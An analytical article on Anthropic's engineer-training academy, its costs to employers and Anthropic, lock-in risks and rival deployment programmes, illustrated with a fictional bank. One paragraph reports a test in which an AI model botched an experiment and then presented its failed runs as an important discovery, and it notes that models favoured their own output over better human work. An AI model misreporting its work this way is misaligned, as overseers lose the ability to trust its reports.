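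Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) used this idea in *The Productivity J-Curve* to explain why productivity is mismeasured. A technology that many industries can use, such as electricity or AI, pays off only after firms invest in new processes, skills and data. These investments use staff time, which appears in the accounts as a cost. What they produce, such as a better set of refund rules, mostly doesn't appear because it isn't sold. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high afterwards, when they benefit from assets the statistics never counted.

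In the bank's disputes department, for example, clerks work 1,000 hours a week and settle 2,000 disputes, or 2.0 an hour. While the bank installs the agent, they spend 150 of those hours rewriting rules, judging old cases and learning the new system. They settle only 1,700 disputes, so measured productivity falls to 1.7 an hour. Once the agent saves 520 hours a week, the clerks can settle all 2,000 disputes in 480 hours, or 4.2 an hour. On a graph, the dip followed by the steep rise looks like the letter J.

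Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, once they counted the hidden investments that went with computer hardware and software.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues looked for the dip among firms that adopted AI before chatbots were common, using Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturers between 2017 and 2021. Adopters' productivity at first fell by 1.33 percentage points, but these firms later grew faster than similar ones. When the researchers tried to correct for stronger firms being more likely to adopt AI, the estimated loss rose to about 60 points, which is hard to believe for an ordinary factory. Older firms lost the most, partly because they let good management habits lapse, such as tracking performance targets.

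Apollo's zero could therefore be the bottom of a J-curve, or no rise may follow. Companies can use the theory to excuse almost any disappointing result by saying that the rise is still to come. To tell the two apart, an outsider could ask what the company has built in the meantime. Work like the bank's new rules and 400 test cases would support the company's claim, but a large bill for unused chatbot subscriptions would not.

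### What an engineer can't decide

According to a statement in Anthropic's announcement, a small team with "the right skills, access to Claude" and deep knowledge of the business can transform a company. The statement doesn't mention authority, which the J-curve suggests such a team would need.

The 520 hours the bank saves each week equal the work of 13 full-time clerks, but the engineer can't turn those hours into money. The head of disputes has to decide whether 13 people will move to other work, leave without being replaced, or stay and answer customers faster. If he decides nothing, the spare time will probably go to longer breaks and other tasks, and the bank's accounts will show the cost of the agent and no benefit. Something like this may have happened to the 3% that Danish workers saved.

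She also can't stop managers from judging clerks by the number of files they handle. She can do nearly all of the building and much of the work of finding out what to build, but most of the reorganising is someone else's job. Kraus told LeadDev that the work needs a person who is "very embedded and critical about the existing processes", but an engineer can criticise a process without being able to change it.

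Knowledge and authority can partly substitute for each other. An engineer who brings careful measurements may persuade a manager who would have ignored a vague proposal. Employers could help by pairing each resident with an executive who has the power to change the process. Anthropic asks for a named project but has not announced that an executive must be named too. Its plan to teach executives later suggests it knows engineers can't change company processes alone.

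### Whether the models will install themselves

Chris Slovak of Unframe finds it odd that companies want AI to reduce their dependence on people but are now, as he told LeadDev, "adding expensive, hard-to-find humans to replace humans". He expects software frameworks to solve most of the problems these engineers handle today. Unframe sells a platform for delivering AI, so it would gain if he were right.

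The arrangement makes sense for a large project. An engineer working full time for 12 weeks puts in about 480 hours, and the bank's agent then saves 520 hours every week. Even if she earns five times as much as a clerk, the bank recovers her pay in under five weeks. Slovak's objection is stronger for an agent that saves ten hours a week, because recovering the same pay would take almost five years.

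Software is already taking over some of the work. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can install and test programs without supervision and fix problems it sees on the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models use a computer, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newsletter Latent Space, which tried the model before its release, put it in a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Palantir has a product called AI FDE, short for AI forward deployed engineer. Users describe what they want in ordinary language, and the agent connects the data and writes the code inside Palantir's software.

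These products handle the technical half of the job, and Epoch AI's tests suggest why the other half may take longer. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Hong and colleagues wrote that it then presented the failures as an important discovery about the models. An agent that installed itself at the bank could make a similar mistake, such as giving itself too little access to the delivery records and then reporting that shops rarely send any. In November, Hong found that models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so someone other than the agent would have to decide whether the installation had succeeded.

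These weaknesses may not last. Claude's best average rose by 17 points between the two tests, which were less than a month apart. In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI several of his own tasks. It failed them all, but he expected it to manage them by the end of the decade. A model that improves at close to the recent pace would manage them much sooner. However, two tests are too few to establish a trend, and Epoch's tasks don't include persuading workers who fear for their jobs.

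Suppose an engineer spends 60% of a 12-week project building and testing, and the rest working with people. If AI makes the building and testing five times as fast, that part shrinks from 7.2 weeks to about 1.4. The other 4.8 weeks stay the same, so the project takes about 6.2 weeks. However fast the AI becomes, the project can't take less than 4.8 weeks unless the work with people also speeds up.

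Whether companies then need fewer engineers depends on how many more projects they start. Imagine a bank with 100 possible uses for AI, only 10 of which are worth 12 weeks of an engineer's time each. Those 10 projects take 120 weeks in total. If each project took six weeks instead, and 25 in total were worth doing, the bank would need 150 weeks of work and have to find more engineers. If only 15 were worth doing, it would need 90 weeks and have engineers to spare.

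Corfield expects demand to grow, and told Millward that these skills are becoming "much more differentiated" as customers give agents more to do. The supply of agents is unlikely to limit that growth. Capacity for running them grew 4.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the computing centres under construction could support more agents than the United States has workers. People will have to find useful work for these agents, which at first will probably mean more projects rather than fewer engineers.

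The work engineers do on each project is likely to change sooner than the number of engineers. By the time the academy's last residents start in late 2027, an AI agent may write most of a project's connectors and tests in an afternoon. An employer choosing between two candidates might then do better to nominate the one its clerks already trust, even if the other writes better code.

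## Who pays for the training and who gains from it

Anthropic's $100 million comes to $10,000 for each of the 10,000 engineers it wants to train. An engineer's employer will probably spend more than that on her salary while she takes part.

### What the $10,000 might cover

Anthropic hasn't explained which costs count towards the $100 million. They could include instructors, classrooms, mentors and assessors, and perhaps free use of Claude during the projects. It also hasn't said whether employers pay a fee, or who pays for flights and hotels. If the $100 million is its planned spending before fees, a fee of $4,000 an engineer, for example, would cut Anthropic's cost from $10,000 to $6,000 each.

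The teaching shouldn't cost $10,000 per engineer. Anthropic advertises about $300,000 a year for its own forward deployed engineers, or roughly $144 an hour. If two of them taught a class of 25 for four days, their pay would come to about $370 per participant. An hour of individual help a week for 12 weeks would add about $1,730, and half a day of assessment about $580, for a total under $2,700. Classrooms, administration and writing the course might double that, which would still leave several thousand of the $10,000 unspent.

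Anthropic could fill that gap cheaply with free use of Claude. A company must file an S-1 before selling shares to the American public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that supplying AI to customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion. That is about 15 cents per dollar of sales, so $5,000 of free use, valued at full price, would cost Anthropic about $750.

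Anthropic is paying far more per person in Claude Corps, its separate fellowship, than in the Academy. It is spending $150 million to place 1,000 people in nonprofits for a year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is spending $150 million to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits*. That is $150,000 each. Salary explains most of the difference, since Claude Corps pays each fellow $85,000 plus benefits, while employers continue to pay the Academy's residents.

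### What the employer pays

Fore reported a median advertised salary of $188,000 for forward deployed engineers. At that salary, an employer would pay an engineer about $2,900 during the four-day course and about $43,400 during 12 weeks of full-time project work. For all 10,000 engineers, this would total $463 million, more than four times Anthropic's commitment. If an engineer worked on her project only two days a week, her employer would pay her about $20,200 for that time and the course.

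Most of this money also buys work for the employer, because the resident spends the 12 weeks on the employer's own project. Only the extra time is a training cost if the employer would have built the system anyway. If the resident needs 12 weeks for a job that an experienced forward deployed engineer would finish in eight, the four extra weeks cost about $14,500 in salary. Adding the course brings the employer's training cost to about $17,400.

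At the fictional bank, a successful agent would repay the $46,300 within weeks, but the bank pays the salary even if the project fails.

The bank also takes on the legal risk of what she builds. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, noted Anthropic's warning that it is unclear when an agent's actions could legally bind the company using it, or whether contractual limits on liability would hold up. An agent that mistakenly promised customers refunds could cost a bank far more than the training did.

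### Skills that a rival can hire away

Even if the training is worth more than it costs, the employer that pays for it may not be the one that benefits. Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964) explains why by distinguishing general training, which makes a worker more productive at many employers, from specific training, which makes her more productive only at the employer that trains her.

An engineer might be worth $200,000 a year to any bank and earn that much. If general training raises her value to $240,000 and other banks can see this, they will offer her up to $240,000. Her own bank then has to match the offer or lose her, and either way it gains nothing from the training. Becker concluded that in a fully competitive job market, firms wouldn't pay for general training, and workers would instead pay for it by accepting lower wages while they learned.

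Specific training, by contrast, lets the employer keep part of the gain. Suppose the engineer instead learns the bank's dispute system, which nobody else uses. Her value rises by $40,000 at this bank and not at all elsewhere. The bank can raise her pay by $10,000, which gives her a reason to stay, and keep the other $30,000.

Becker argued that poaching doesn't prevent general training as long as workers can pay for it. But a senior engineer with a mortgage may refuse a 12-week pay cut, and her employer would probably be embarrassed to suggest one. If neither pays, she goes untrained even though the training is worth the money. An employer could ask her to repay the cost if she leaves within two years, although some places, including California, restrict such agreements.

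Firms do pay for general skills, however. German companies, for example, have long paid to train apprentices who can later work for competitors. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argue in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998) and *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (1999) that firms do this because training often raises a worker's productivity by more than it raises the pay she could get elsewhere. Rivals may not know how good she is, and looking for a new job takes time. Minimum wages and union pay scales can have a similar effect, because they raise the pay of less skilled workers towards that of skilled ones.

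In the bank's case, the training still raises the engineer's value by $40,000, but rivals are unsure of her skill and offer only $15,000 more than before. The bank matches that and keeps $25,000 a year. It recovers $46,300 in less than two years, so it has good reason to pay for the training, though Becker would have expected it not to.

The badge could weaken that reason. If rivals trust it as proof that she is good, they might offer her $30,000 more instead of $15,000. The bank would then keep only $10,000 a year and need more than four and a half years to recover its money. A more trustworthy badge therefore helps the engineer but makes her employer's investment riskier.

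Acemoglu and Pischke argue in *Certification of Training and Training Outcomes* (2000), however, that workers put more effort into training when other employers will recognise the result, and that this effort can make the training worth more to the firm as well. This seems plausible for the residency, where an engineer who has to persuade a hostile department to release its records may try harder if a badge depends on it.

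Consultancies have less to fear from poaching than banks do, because they can immediately charge clients more for an engineer with the badge, while a bank has no client to bill for the engineer's work. If Capgemini could charge an extra $300 a day for a badge holder over 200 days, it would take in an extra $60,000 in the first year. This may help explain why five of the eight employers Anthropic has named are consultancies, though Anthropic already had close ties with several of them.

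Anthropic itself might be the company most likely to hire residents away from their employers. It hires forward deployed engineers, and some of its roles pay as much as $400,000, according to Fore. It also interviews, mentors and assesses the residents, so it will know better than any other outside employer which ones are excellent. Employers might want Anthropic to promise not to recruit residents, but such a promise would limit the engineers' choices and can break competition law.

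### Why a product's maker can afford to pay

Skill with Claude is general by Becker's definition, since thousands of companies use Claude. But it is worth most at those companies, so Anthropic can gain whichever of them an engineer works for. If a resident leaves Morgan Stanley for another bank that uses Claude, Morgan Stanley loses her skill, but Anthropic can still benefit from it. Anthropic may even gain from the move, because the system she built at Morgan Stanley can keep running while she builds another at the new bank.

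If 15 of every 100 badge holders changed employers in a year, and 12 of those 15 went to companies that use Claude, employers would lose 15% of the people they paid to train, while Anthropic would lose only 3%. Anthropic would therefore be in a better position to pay for this training than any of the employers, much as Becker's bank is willing to teach its own dispute system.

This also gives Anthropic a reason to favour some lessons over others. Most of the benefit of teaching an engineer to set up Claude Code goes to companies that pay Anthropic, but if she learns to choose a good task and test an agent on old cases, she can use those skills with a model from OpenAI or Google. Anthropic faces a version of the employer's problem, since rivals can benefit from training it paid for. The academy teaches security reviews and handovers anyway, probably because projects fail without them and companies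 don't use Claude much when their projects fail.

### How much extra use repays $10,000

The amount Anthropic needs to sell depends on which costs it subtracts. On the figures Kahn reported, it keeps about 85 cents of each dollar after the direct cost of supplying customers. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives the same margin. The sum is then simple:

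$10,000 ÷ 0.85 ≈ $11,800

Stricter measures of profit require more spending. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on all its computing, which left about 52 cents of each dollar. Adjusted operating margin also subtracts most other costs, such as salaries, but not pay in shares or some charitable charges. Tully put this margin at 10% for the first half of the year. It was 15% in the third quarter, according to an updated filing reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The last column of the table uses the fictional bank, which would pay $2 for Claude to handle each of its 2,000 weekly disputes, or $4,000 a week.

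| What Anthropic keeps of each dollar | Extra spending that repays $10,000 | Time at the fictional bank |
|---|---|---|
| 85 cents, after the direct cost of supplying customers | $11,800 | 3 weeks |
| 52 cents, after all computing costs | $19,300 | 5 weeks |
| 15 cents, adjusted operating margin, third quarter | $66,700 | 17 weeks |
| 10 cents, adjusted operating margin, first half | $100,000 | 25 weeks |

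The 85% figure is probably most accurate for an additional project at an existing customer. Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on developing new models, and that spending doesn't rise when a bank handles more disputes.

That figure is still somewhat generous. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing capacity rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long contracts. If it has to serve new demand this way, it keeps less of each extra dollar of revenue. Cloud companies also take a share when customers buy Claude through them, yet Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If a cloud company took 25 cents of each dollar and the accounts did not already count that share as a direct cost, Anthropic would keep 60 cents and need about $16,700 in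 revenue.

Only spending that the residency causes should count. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that for every $100,000 a group of customers spent in one year, the same group spent about $900,000 the next. With spending rising that fast, Anthropic could easily credit the academy with sales it would have made anyway. If three-quarters of the bank's new spending would have happened without the residency, each payback period in the table becomes four times as long.

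A good engineer may even reduce her employer's bill, by choosing a cheaper model or advising against using an agent. Anthropic would then lose money on her training, at least at first. It can afford the loss, because $100 million is about 13 hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate and roughly 3% of the $3.17 billion that Franzen says it spent on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of the year.

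The total gain would also be modest for a company of this size. If each of the 10,000 engineers built something as successful as the bank's agent, they would add about $2.1 billion a year to Anthropic's sales. That is about 21 times the programme's $100 million, but only about 3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

### Large customers and cloud partners

Keeping existing customers may be worth more to Anthropic than the extra use. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based fees, Kahn reported, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has much less freedom with its own suppliers. By early November, it had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. Customers had committed to spend about $10.8 billion with Anthropic as of June, less than it earned in the following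 three months.

The bank could easily cancel a chatbot subscription, but if it dropped an agent that handles 2,000 disputes a week, it would need a replacement or clerks to do the work. Projects like this would make Anthropic's income steadier even if they added little to it. They would also help Anthropic answer customers who doubt that AI is worth the price. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by Bain, one of the academy's first employers, 40% reported savings of less than 10% from AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

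Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to McEachran's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). In *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, 程 (2026) calculated that this was about $552 million each and repeated some investors' guess that the two were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which offer rival models as well as Claude.

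This dependence has since fallen. In 2026, the five largest customers together provided about 25% of revenue, and none provided more than 10%. McEachran says these figures cover the first nine months of the year, but the accounts in that filing ended in June, so they probably cover only the first six. In the year to the end of September, more than 1,900 customers each brought in over $1 million, and about 250 brought in over $10 million. Anthropic still expects to "derive a significant portion of our revenue from a limited number of customers".

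The academy could help widen this group if it attracts companies that currently spend little on Claude. The first named employers are mostly firms that already had large deals with Anthropic. But the consultancies among them may bring in new customers, because each can install Claude at many other companies.

Anthropic depends even more on the cloud companies that sell Claude. McEachran reported that 47% of its 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google, and that the share through cloud companies was 48% in 2026. So if a resident's employer buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon earns money from her project without paying for her training. 程 points out that the same few companies are Anthropic's investors, suppliers, sales channels and competitors. Anthropic states in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that "strategic business partners" hold most of its non-voting shares. These partners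 therefore also gain when the shares rise.

### The academy and the share sale

Anthropic announced the academy 24 days before it published the filing. IT之家 connected the two, and Commonwealth Bank's and Morgan Stanley's interests in the sale are another link. But no resident could have finished the 12 weeks before the shares began trading, so the academy can hardly have affected the sales figures that investors saw, though it could have affected their expectations.

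The share price depends heavily on those expectations. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, roughly 26 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The fictional bank's agent brings in $208,000 a year. If investors applied the same multiple to that revenue, it would add about $5.4 million to Anthropic's value. This estimate is rough, because the share price already includes a lot of expected growth, but it shows why shareholders might care about the academy more than its direct profit would suggest.

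Anthropic also has reasons beyond profit. As a public benefit corporation, it must legally balance shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Training engineers to limit an agent's access and test it properly fits that purpose. It also suits shareholders, so the academy is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if its purpose and their interests conflicted.

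### What is costly to move to another model

A company that has built its processes around Claude may find it hard to leave. Franzen argued that buyers should consider how easily they could move their work to another provider, partly because Anthropic has sometimes wanted more computing capacity than cloud companies would supply. A shortage could leave the company with a slow or unavailable agent, even if it was happy with the price.

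Most of what the engineer has learned about the bank would carry over to another model. She would still know how the clerks work, which disputes are risky and whom to ask for access. The 400 test cases, the refund rules and the logs would be just as useful, and so would most of the connections if she had built them with the Model Context Protocol.

She would have to revise her detailed instructions to the model, because an instruction that makes Claude suitably cautious might make another model refuse far too many refunds. She would also have to rerun all the tests and rewrite whatever failed. The security team would need to examine the new supplier, and the clerks would have to get used to different mistakes. Anything that relies on Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code or Claude Tag, might need replacing entirely.

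Her design therefore affects how easily the bank can leave. If a rival offered to run the agent for 30% less, the bank would save $62,400 a year. With a portable design, she might need six weeks to move it, at a cost of about $21,700 in salary, which the bank would recover in four months. If she had relied heavily on Anthropic's own products, the move might take six months and cost $94,000. The bank would need a year and a half to recover that, so it might stay and pay the higher price.

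Contracts can bind the bank to Anthropic more firmly than the software does. Kahn reported that Anthropic has been trying to move business customers onto multi-year contracts that they can't cancel, which offer lower prices in return for a minimum spend. If the bank had promised to spend $200,000 a year until 2029, switching to a cheaper model in 2027 would save it very little. The engineer probably won't negotiate that contract, but an executive might sign it because the engineer's agent worked so well.

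### Whether the advice is neutral

An engineer at Novo Nordisk who recommends Claude for everything will have to live with the results. A consultant's neutrality is more of a concern because she can recommend Claude to a client and leave. She may not mean to mislead anyone, but after 12 weeks of building with Claude, she knows how it behaves and can predict what a project will cost, which she could only guess at with another model. Claude could then be the sensible choice for her even if a different engineer would get better results from a rival model.

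Her firm has its own incentives to recommend Claude. Consultancies need Claude customers to reach the higher tiers of Anthropic's partner network, which also gives them training and marketing support. Clients may not know about these incentives when a consultancy recommends Claude.

Evidence from medicine suggests that small favours can affect professional judgement. In *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (2016), Colette DeJong and colleagues compared American doctors' prescriptions with records of meals drug companies had bought them. Doctors who had accepted even one meal, typically worth less than $20, prescribed the promoted brand more often than other doctors. The meals may not have caused this, since companies may invite doctors who already like their drugs. But free training worth $10,000 is a much bigger favour, and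 a consultant might well not notice any effect on her judgement.

Clients can protect themselves fairly cheaply by asking what the consultancy receives from each supplier and by requesting test results from at least two suppliers' models on the same cases. They can also pay one firm to recommend a system and another to build it. This is slower, and the first firm won't have to make its own recommendation work, so it probably makes sense only for large projects.

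### Common standards and several suppliers

Corfield told Millward that the residency will create "a common set of standards" for customers and partners. A client could then expect similar work from a badge holder at Accenture and one at a boutique firm, and could replace one with the other. The client would depend less on a particular consultancy, but no less on Claude, because Anthropic writes the standards and every resident builds with its model.

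Technical standards are a better reply. Anthropic's Agent Skills, for example, are folders of instructions that an agent opens when it needs them for a task. The bank could write its refund procedure as a Skill and use it with another supplier's agent. More than 70 agent platforms, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, have adopted the format since Anthropic published it in December 2025. Two models can produce different decisions from the same procedure, but the engineer at least has a starting point.

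Many companies already use several suppliers. 程 notes that a lot of business customers want more than one model, and that replacing them all would be costly. The bank could send 5% of its disputes, or 100 a week, to a rival's model and compare the results. At $2 each, this would cost $10,400 a year. The bank would then have a tested second agent and a stronger position in its next price talks with Anthropic.

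Most of the academy's consultancies also work with Anthropic's rivals, so they can offer a client another model and have less reason to defend Claude when it does badly. An Accenture team might include one engineer with Anthropic's badge and another trained with Google, and ask each to criticise the other's proposal. That should make the choice between models fairer. The firm would still be no more likely to recommend clearer card statements instead of an agent, because it can charge for building an agent whichever model the client chooses.

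## Other ways of supplying deployment engineers

A company that wants AI engineers on site can borrow them from an AI or cloud supplier, or hire beginners and train them, instead of sending people to the academy. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft announced units that lend engineers to customers. Together they account for the roughly $9 billion that Forrester counted.

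### Engineers on loan from a supplier

The OpenAI Deployment Company employs its own engineers and has acquired many of them by buying other firms. At its launch in May, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, an engineering consultancy that had worked for Tesco and Virgin Atlantic and had about 150 deployment specialists. The unit later agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir, which would give it hundreds of forward deployed engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*. In April, Google Cloud (2026) had named Northslope among the firms that would set up practices for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product. The purchase would therefore move engineers from a rival's partner to OpenAI without adding any to the market.

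OpenAI set up the unit with 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators, which provided at least $4 billion in initial funding. Its engineers first look for where AI would help a customer most. They then choose a few processes with the customer's managers and build systems for those processes. The systems stay when the engineers leave, but OpenAI's launch announcement did not mention training the customer's own engineers to maintain them, and it gave no prices.

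Microsoft said its Frontier Company, backed by $2.5 billion, would place 6,000 "industry and engineering experts" with customers. The experts work for Microsoft, because the unit isn't a separate company, and many probably worked there already. In *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the ‘Frontier Company’*, Foley (2026) cited sources who described the unit as a make-over of existing consulting and cloud teams. She wrote that the 6,000 include salespeople and that the $2.5 billion may not be new money.

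Lane Shelton, an adviser at the research firm where Foley works, expects Microsoft to install systems for free and earn the money back when customers use its AI services. He warned that an engineer who helps design a customer's systems is also building Microsoft's product plans into them. Microsoft says that customers can choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and that it won't use their data to train models in ways that help competitors. A customer could then replace the model fairly easily but would still depend on Microsoft's platform.

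Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, announced its $1 billion unit on 30 June. Quartz (2026) reported that each customer would get a team of five or six engineers for about 45 days, drawn from a workforce in the thousands. Bensinger, reporting for Reuters, wrote five to six teams instead, but Quartz's version is more plausible for a single customer. If 3,000 engineers worked in teams of six for 45 days per customer, they could serve 500 customers at a time and about 4,000 a year.

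Customers pay Amazon a fixed price tied to results instead of an hourly rate, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026). If the work takes longer than planned, Amazon should bear much of the extra cost. Amazon's $1 billion investment also covers credits and money for partners. Amazon is using its own money, according to The Next Web's *AWS is spending $1bn to put its engineers inside customers’ offices* (2026), while OpenAI and Anthropic brought in investors.

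Amazon gives the clearest account of what its engineers leave behind. The agents they build run in the customer's own cloud account and come with written operating instructions. During the project, the customer's engineers first watch, then help build, and finally run the system themselves. Amazon calls this self-sufficiency, though the customer keeps paying Amazon for the cloud service.

Anthropic formed its services company in May with the bank Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. The backers committed about $1.5 billion, according to *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Goldman Sachs is also a founding partner of OpenAI's unit, so it stands to gain whichever does better.

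The services company has its own engineers, and staff from Anthropic's applied AI team work alongside them. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) names community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems as likely customers. At a group of doctors' practices, for example, the engineers might sit with clinicians and build tools to reduce the time clinicians spend on paperwork. Anthropic has not published what customers will pay.

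These engineers may never completely leave. Anthropic promises long-term support, and GIC (2026), the Singaporean state investor and one of the backers, says the company will maintain systems as well as build them. This suits customers who have nobody to look after an agent, but it gives them little reason to learn to do it themselves.

Salesforce has also lent engineers, free of charge, to selected customers, whom its account executives had to nominate. It planned to start selling the service later. It left most of the installation work to its partners.

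### Beginners in Claude Corps and at Salesforce

Anthropic opened Claude Corps in June 2026 to people with less than two years of full-time work experience, whatever their education. CodePath employs the fellows, Anthropic pays for them, and each works full time at a nonprofit for a year. Anthropic says they will get intensive training at the start and then five hours of training a week. Over 50 weeks, the weekly training alone adds up to 250 hours, about eight times the length of the academy's four-day course.

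The nonprofits don't pay the fellows' salaries. At least 400 nonprofits will take part, and each gets a $10,000 grant and free Claude credits, according to Gamboa (2026), in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*. After the year, a food bank, for example, keeps whatever its fellow has built but may lose the person who understands it best, and $10,000 wouldn't pay a replacement for long. Fellows could reduce this problem by spending their last months teaching a permanent employee to run the system.

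Another nonprofit, Social Finance, will measure the results, including whether the host organisations have made progress. The first 100 fellows were due to start in October 2026, so there will be no full-year results before autumn 2027.

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, is hiring beginners for a different purpose. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, promised in April 2026 to hire 1,000 recent graduates (Angelo, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says AI won’t kill entry-level jobs*). That total includes interns, so fewer than 1,000 of the jobs will be permanent.

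Salesforce calls these recruits Builders and will employ them in engineering, product and sales. They will mainly work on its own software, including Agentforce, its product for building agents. Customers might therefore get a better product without working with a Builder. Some Builders could later become deployment engineers if they learn the product well and move to customer projects.

Beginners can be quick to learn new tools, and the academy's rules exclude many people who would make good engineers in a few years. But deployment engineers also have to tell department heads when a project is a bad idea, which is hard in a first job. Beginners are probably a better choice for a small charity that wants help with grant applications than for a bank that wants to automate refunds.

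### Why the money per head differs so much

Dividing each programme's announced money by the number of people gives very different amounts.

| Programme | Announced money | People | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Frontier Academy | $100 million | 10,000 | $10,000 |
| Claude Corps | $150 million | 1,000 | $150,000 |
| Microsoft Frontier Company | $2.5 billion | 6,000 | About $417,000 |
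| OpenAI Deployment Company | More than $4 billion | About 150 from Tomoro | More than $26 million |

OpenAI raised the money to buy firms and expand, and has since agreed to add Northslope's staff, so it clearly isn't spending $26 million on each engineer. The other amounts cover different costs, so interpreting them takes almost as much care.

Anthropic's $10,000 excludes the engineer's salary, whereas the Claude Corps figure includes $85,000 in pay. Grants to 400 hosts would add $4,000 per fellow, leaving $61,000 for benefits, training, mentors, Claude credits and administration. Microsoft's $417,000 presumably includes the pay of experienced staff, but the company hasn't said how many years it covers.

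A fairer comparison would include salary and divide the total by the weeks of work. Adding the $46,300 an employer pays a full-time resident brings the academy's total to $56,300, or about $4,700 per project week. A Claude Corps fellow costs about $2,900 a week. Microsoft's figure is about $8,000 a week if the money lasts one year, or $2,700 if it lasts three.

Even these weekly figures don't account for later projects. An engineer trained at the academy can lead another project for her employer without another $10,000 from Anthropic. A customer that borrows a Microsoft engineer may need to borrow one again for its next project, but the engineer can do the job from the first day.

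### Whether the academy is the first of its kind

At least four rivals had already announced training for other companies' engineers when Anthropic launched the academy. In its launch announcement, Anthropic nonetheless calls the academy "the first of its kind from an AI company", and Corfield described the residency to Millward in almost the same words.

The programme most similar to Anthropic's is OpenAI's Forward Deployed Experts, for consultants working on difficult projects. OpenAI (2026) announced a trial of it on 14 June. Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partner programme, said OpenAI's own deployment staff would teach it at the company's headquarters. She wanted to "build out a bench" of such people at partners, according to CRN's *OpenAI's New Partner Network*. In October, Shambhavi described the residency's purpose in much the same way.

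Microsoft offers its partners' engineers a training course based on what it uses to prepare its own forward deployed engineers, and awards an individual credential to those who complete it. Engineers have to prove they can build agents, connect them to real systems and make them secure, according to Technology Record's *Microsoft introduces new training and accreditations for AI-focused partners*. Microsoft has a badge with a similar name, Frontier Transformation Engineer. It says engineers earn the badge through certifications, hands-on training and "project readiness", which may mean preparing for a customer's project rather than completing one.

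Amazon has extended its unit to consultancies and is building teams there with Amazon credentials, according to Pinapala's *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners*. Google's forward deployed engineers teach partners in practical workshops, according to CRN's *Google’s $750 Million Partner Fund Targets AI Agent Era Channel Paradigm Shift*. They also work beside consultants from firms such as Accenture, Capgemini and Deloitte on customers' projects. A consultant could learn as much from working with them as a resident does from her mentors.

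So Anthropic was not the first AI company to have its own deployment engineers train other firms' staff. Its claim is easier to defend for the combination its residency offers, which is that it accepts customers' employees as well as consultants, requires each engineer to lead a real project for 12 weeks, and awards the badge only after that. The four rival programmes are for partners, and none of the companies describes the same sequence. Amazon teaches customers' engineers during real projects, but its own engineers lead the work.

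OpenAI also aims to train 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026. That target is better compared with the 175,000 certifications Anthropic had issued by October than with the academy's target of 10,000. Neither certification figure measures how many people can take an agent into production.

### Should a mid-sized insurer borrow, train or hire?

Suppose an insurer with 1,200 employees wants an agent that reads builders' estimates for storm damage and drafts a summary for the claims handler. The insurer has good programmers but no senior engineer who has built with AI.

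The insurer could try to hire a deployment engineer. At the median advertised salary of $188,000, plus benefits and other costs, an engineer might cost $250,000 a year. Nobody at the insurer could easily tell a strong candidate from a weak one, and the academy's badge won't help until Anthropic starts awarding it in 2027. A recent graduate would cost less but would have no experienced colleague to learn from. A Claude Corps fellow has a mentor from CodePath and can take technical questions to Anthropic, but the insurer can't host one because it isn't a nonprofit.

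Training a programmer through the academy would be much cheaper, at $46,300 in salary. She already knows the claims system, but she may lack the experience Anthropic looks for in building with language models and helping others adopt AI. If she got a place, she might return as the only person in the company able to judge whether her agent was safe.

Borrowing engineers would bring in people who have done this work before. A team of five or six from Amazon, working for 45 days, would provide 32 to 39 weeks of engineering, about three times as much as one resident. Amazon doesn't publish its prices, but suppose it quoted $300,000.

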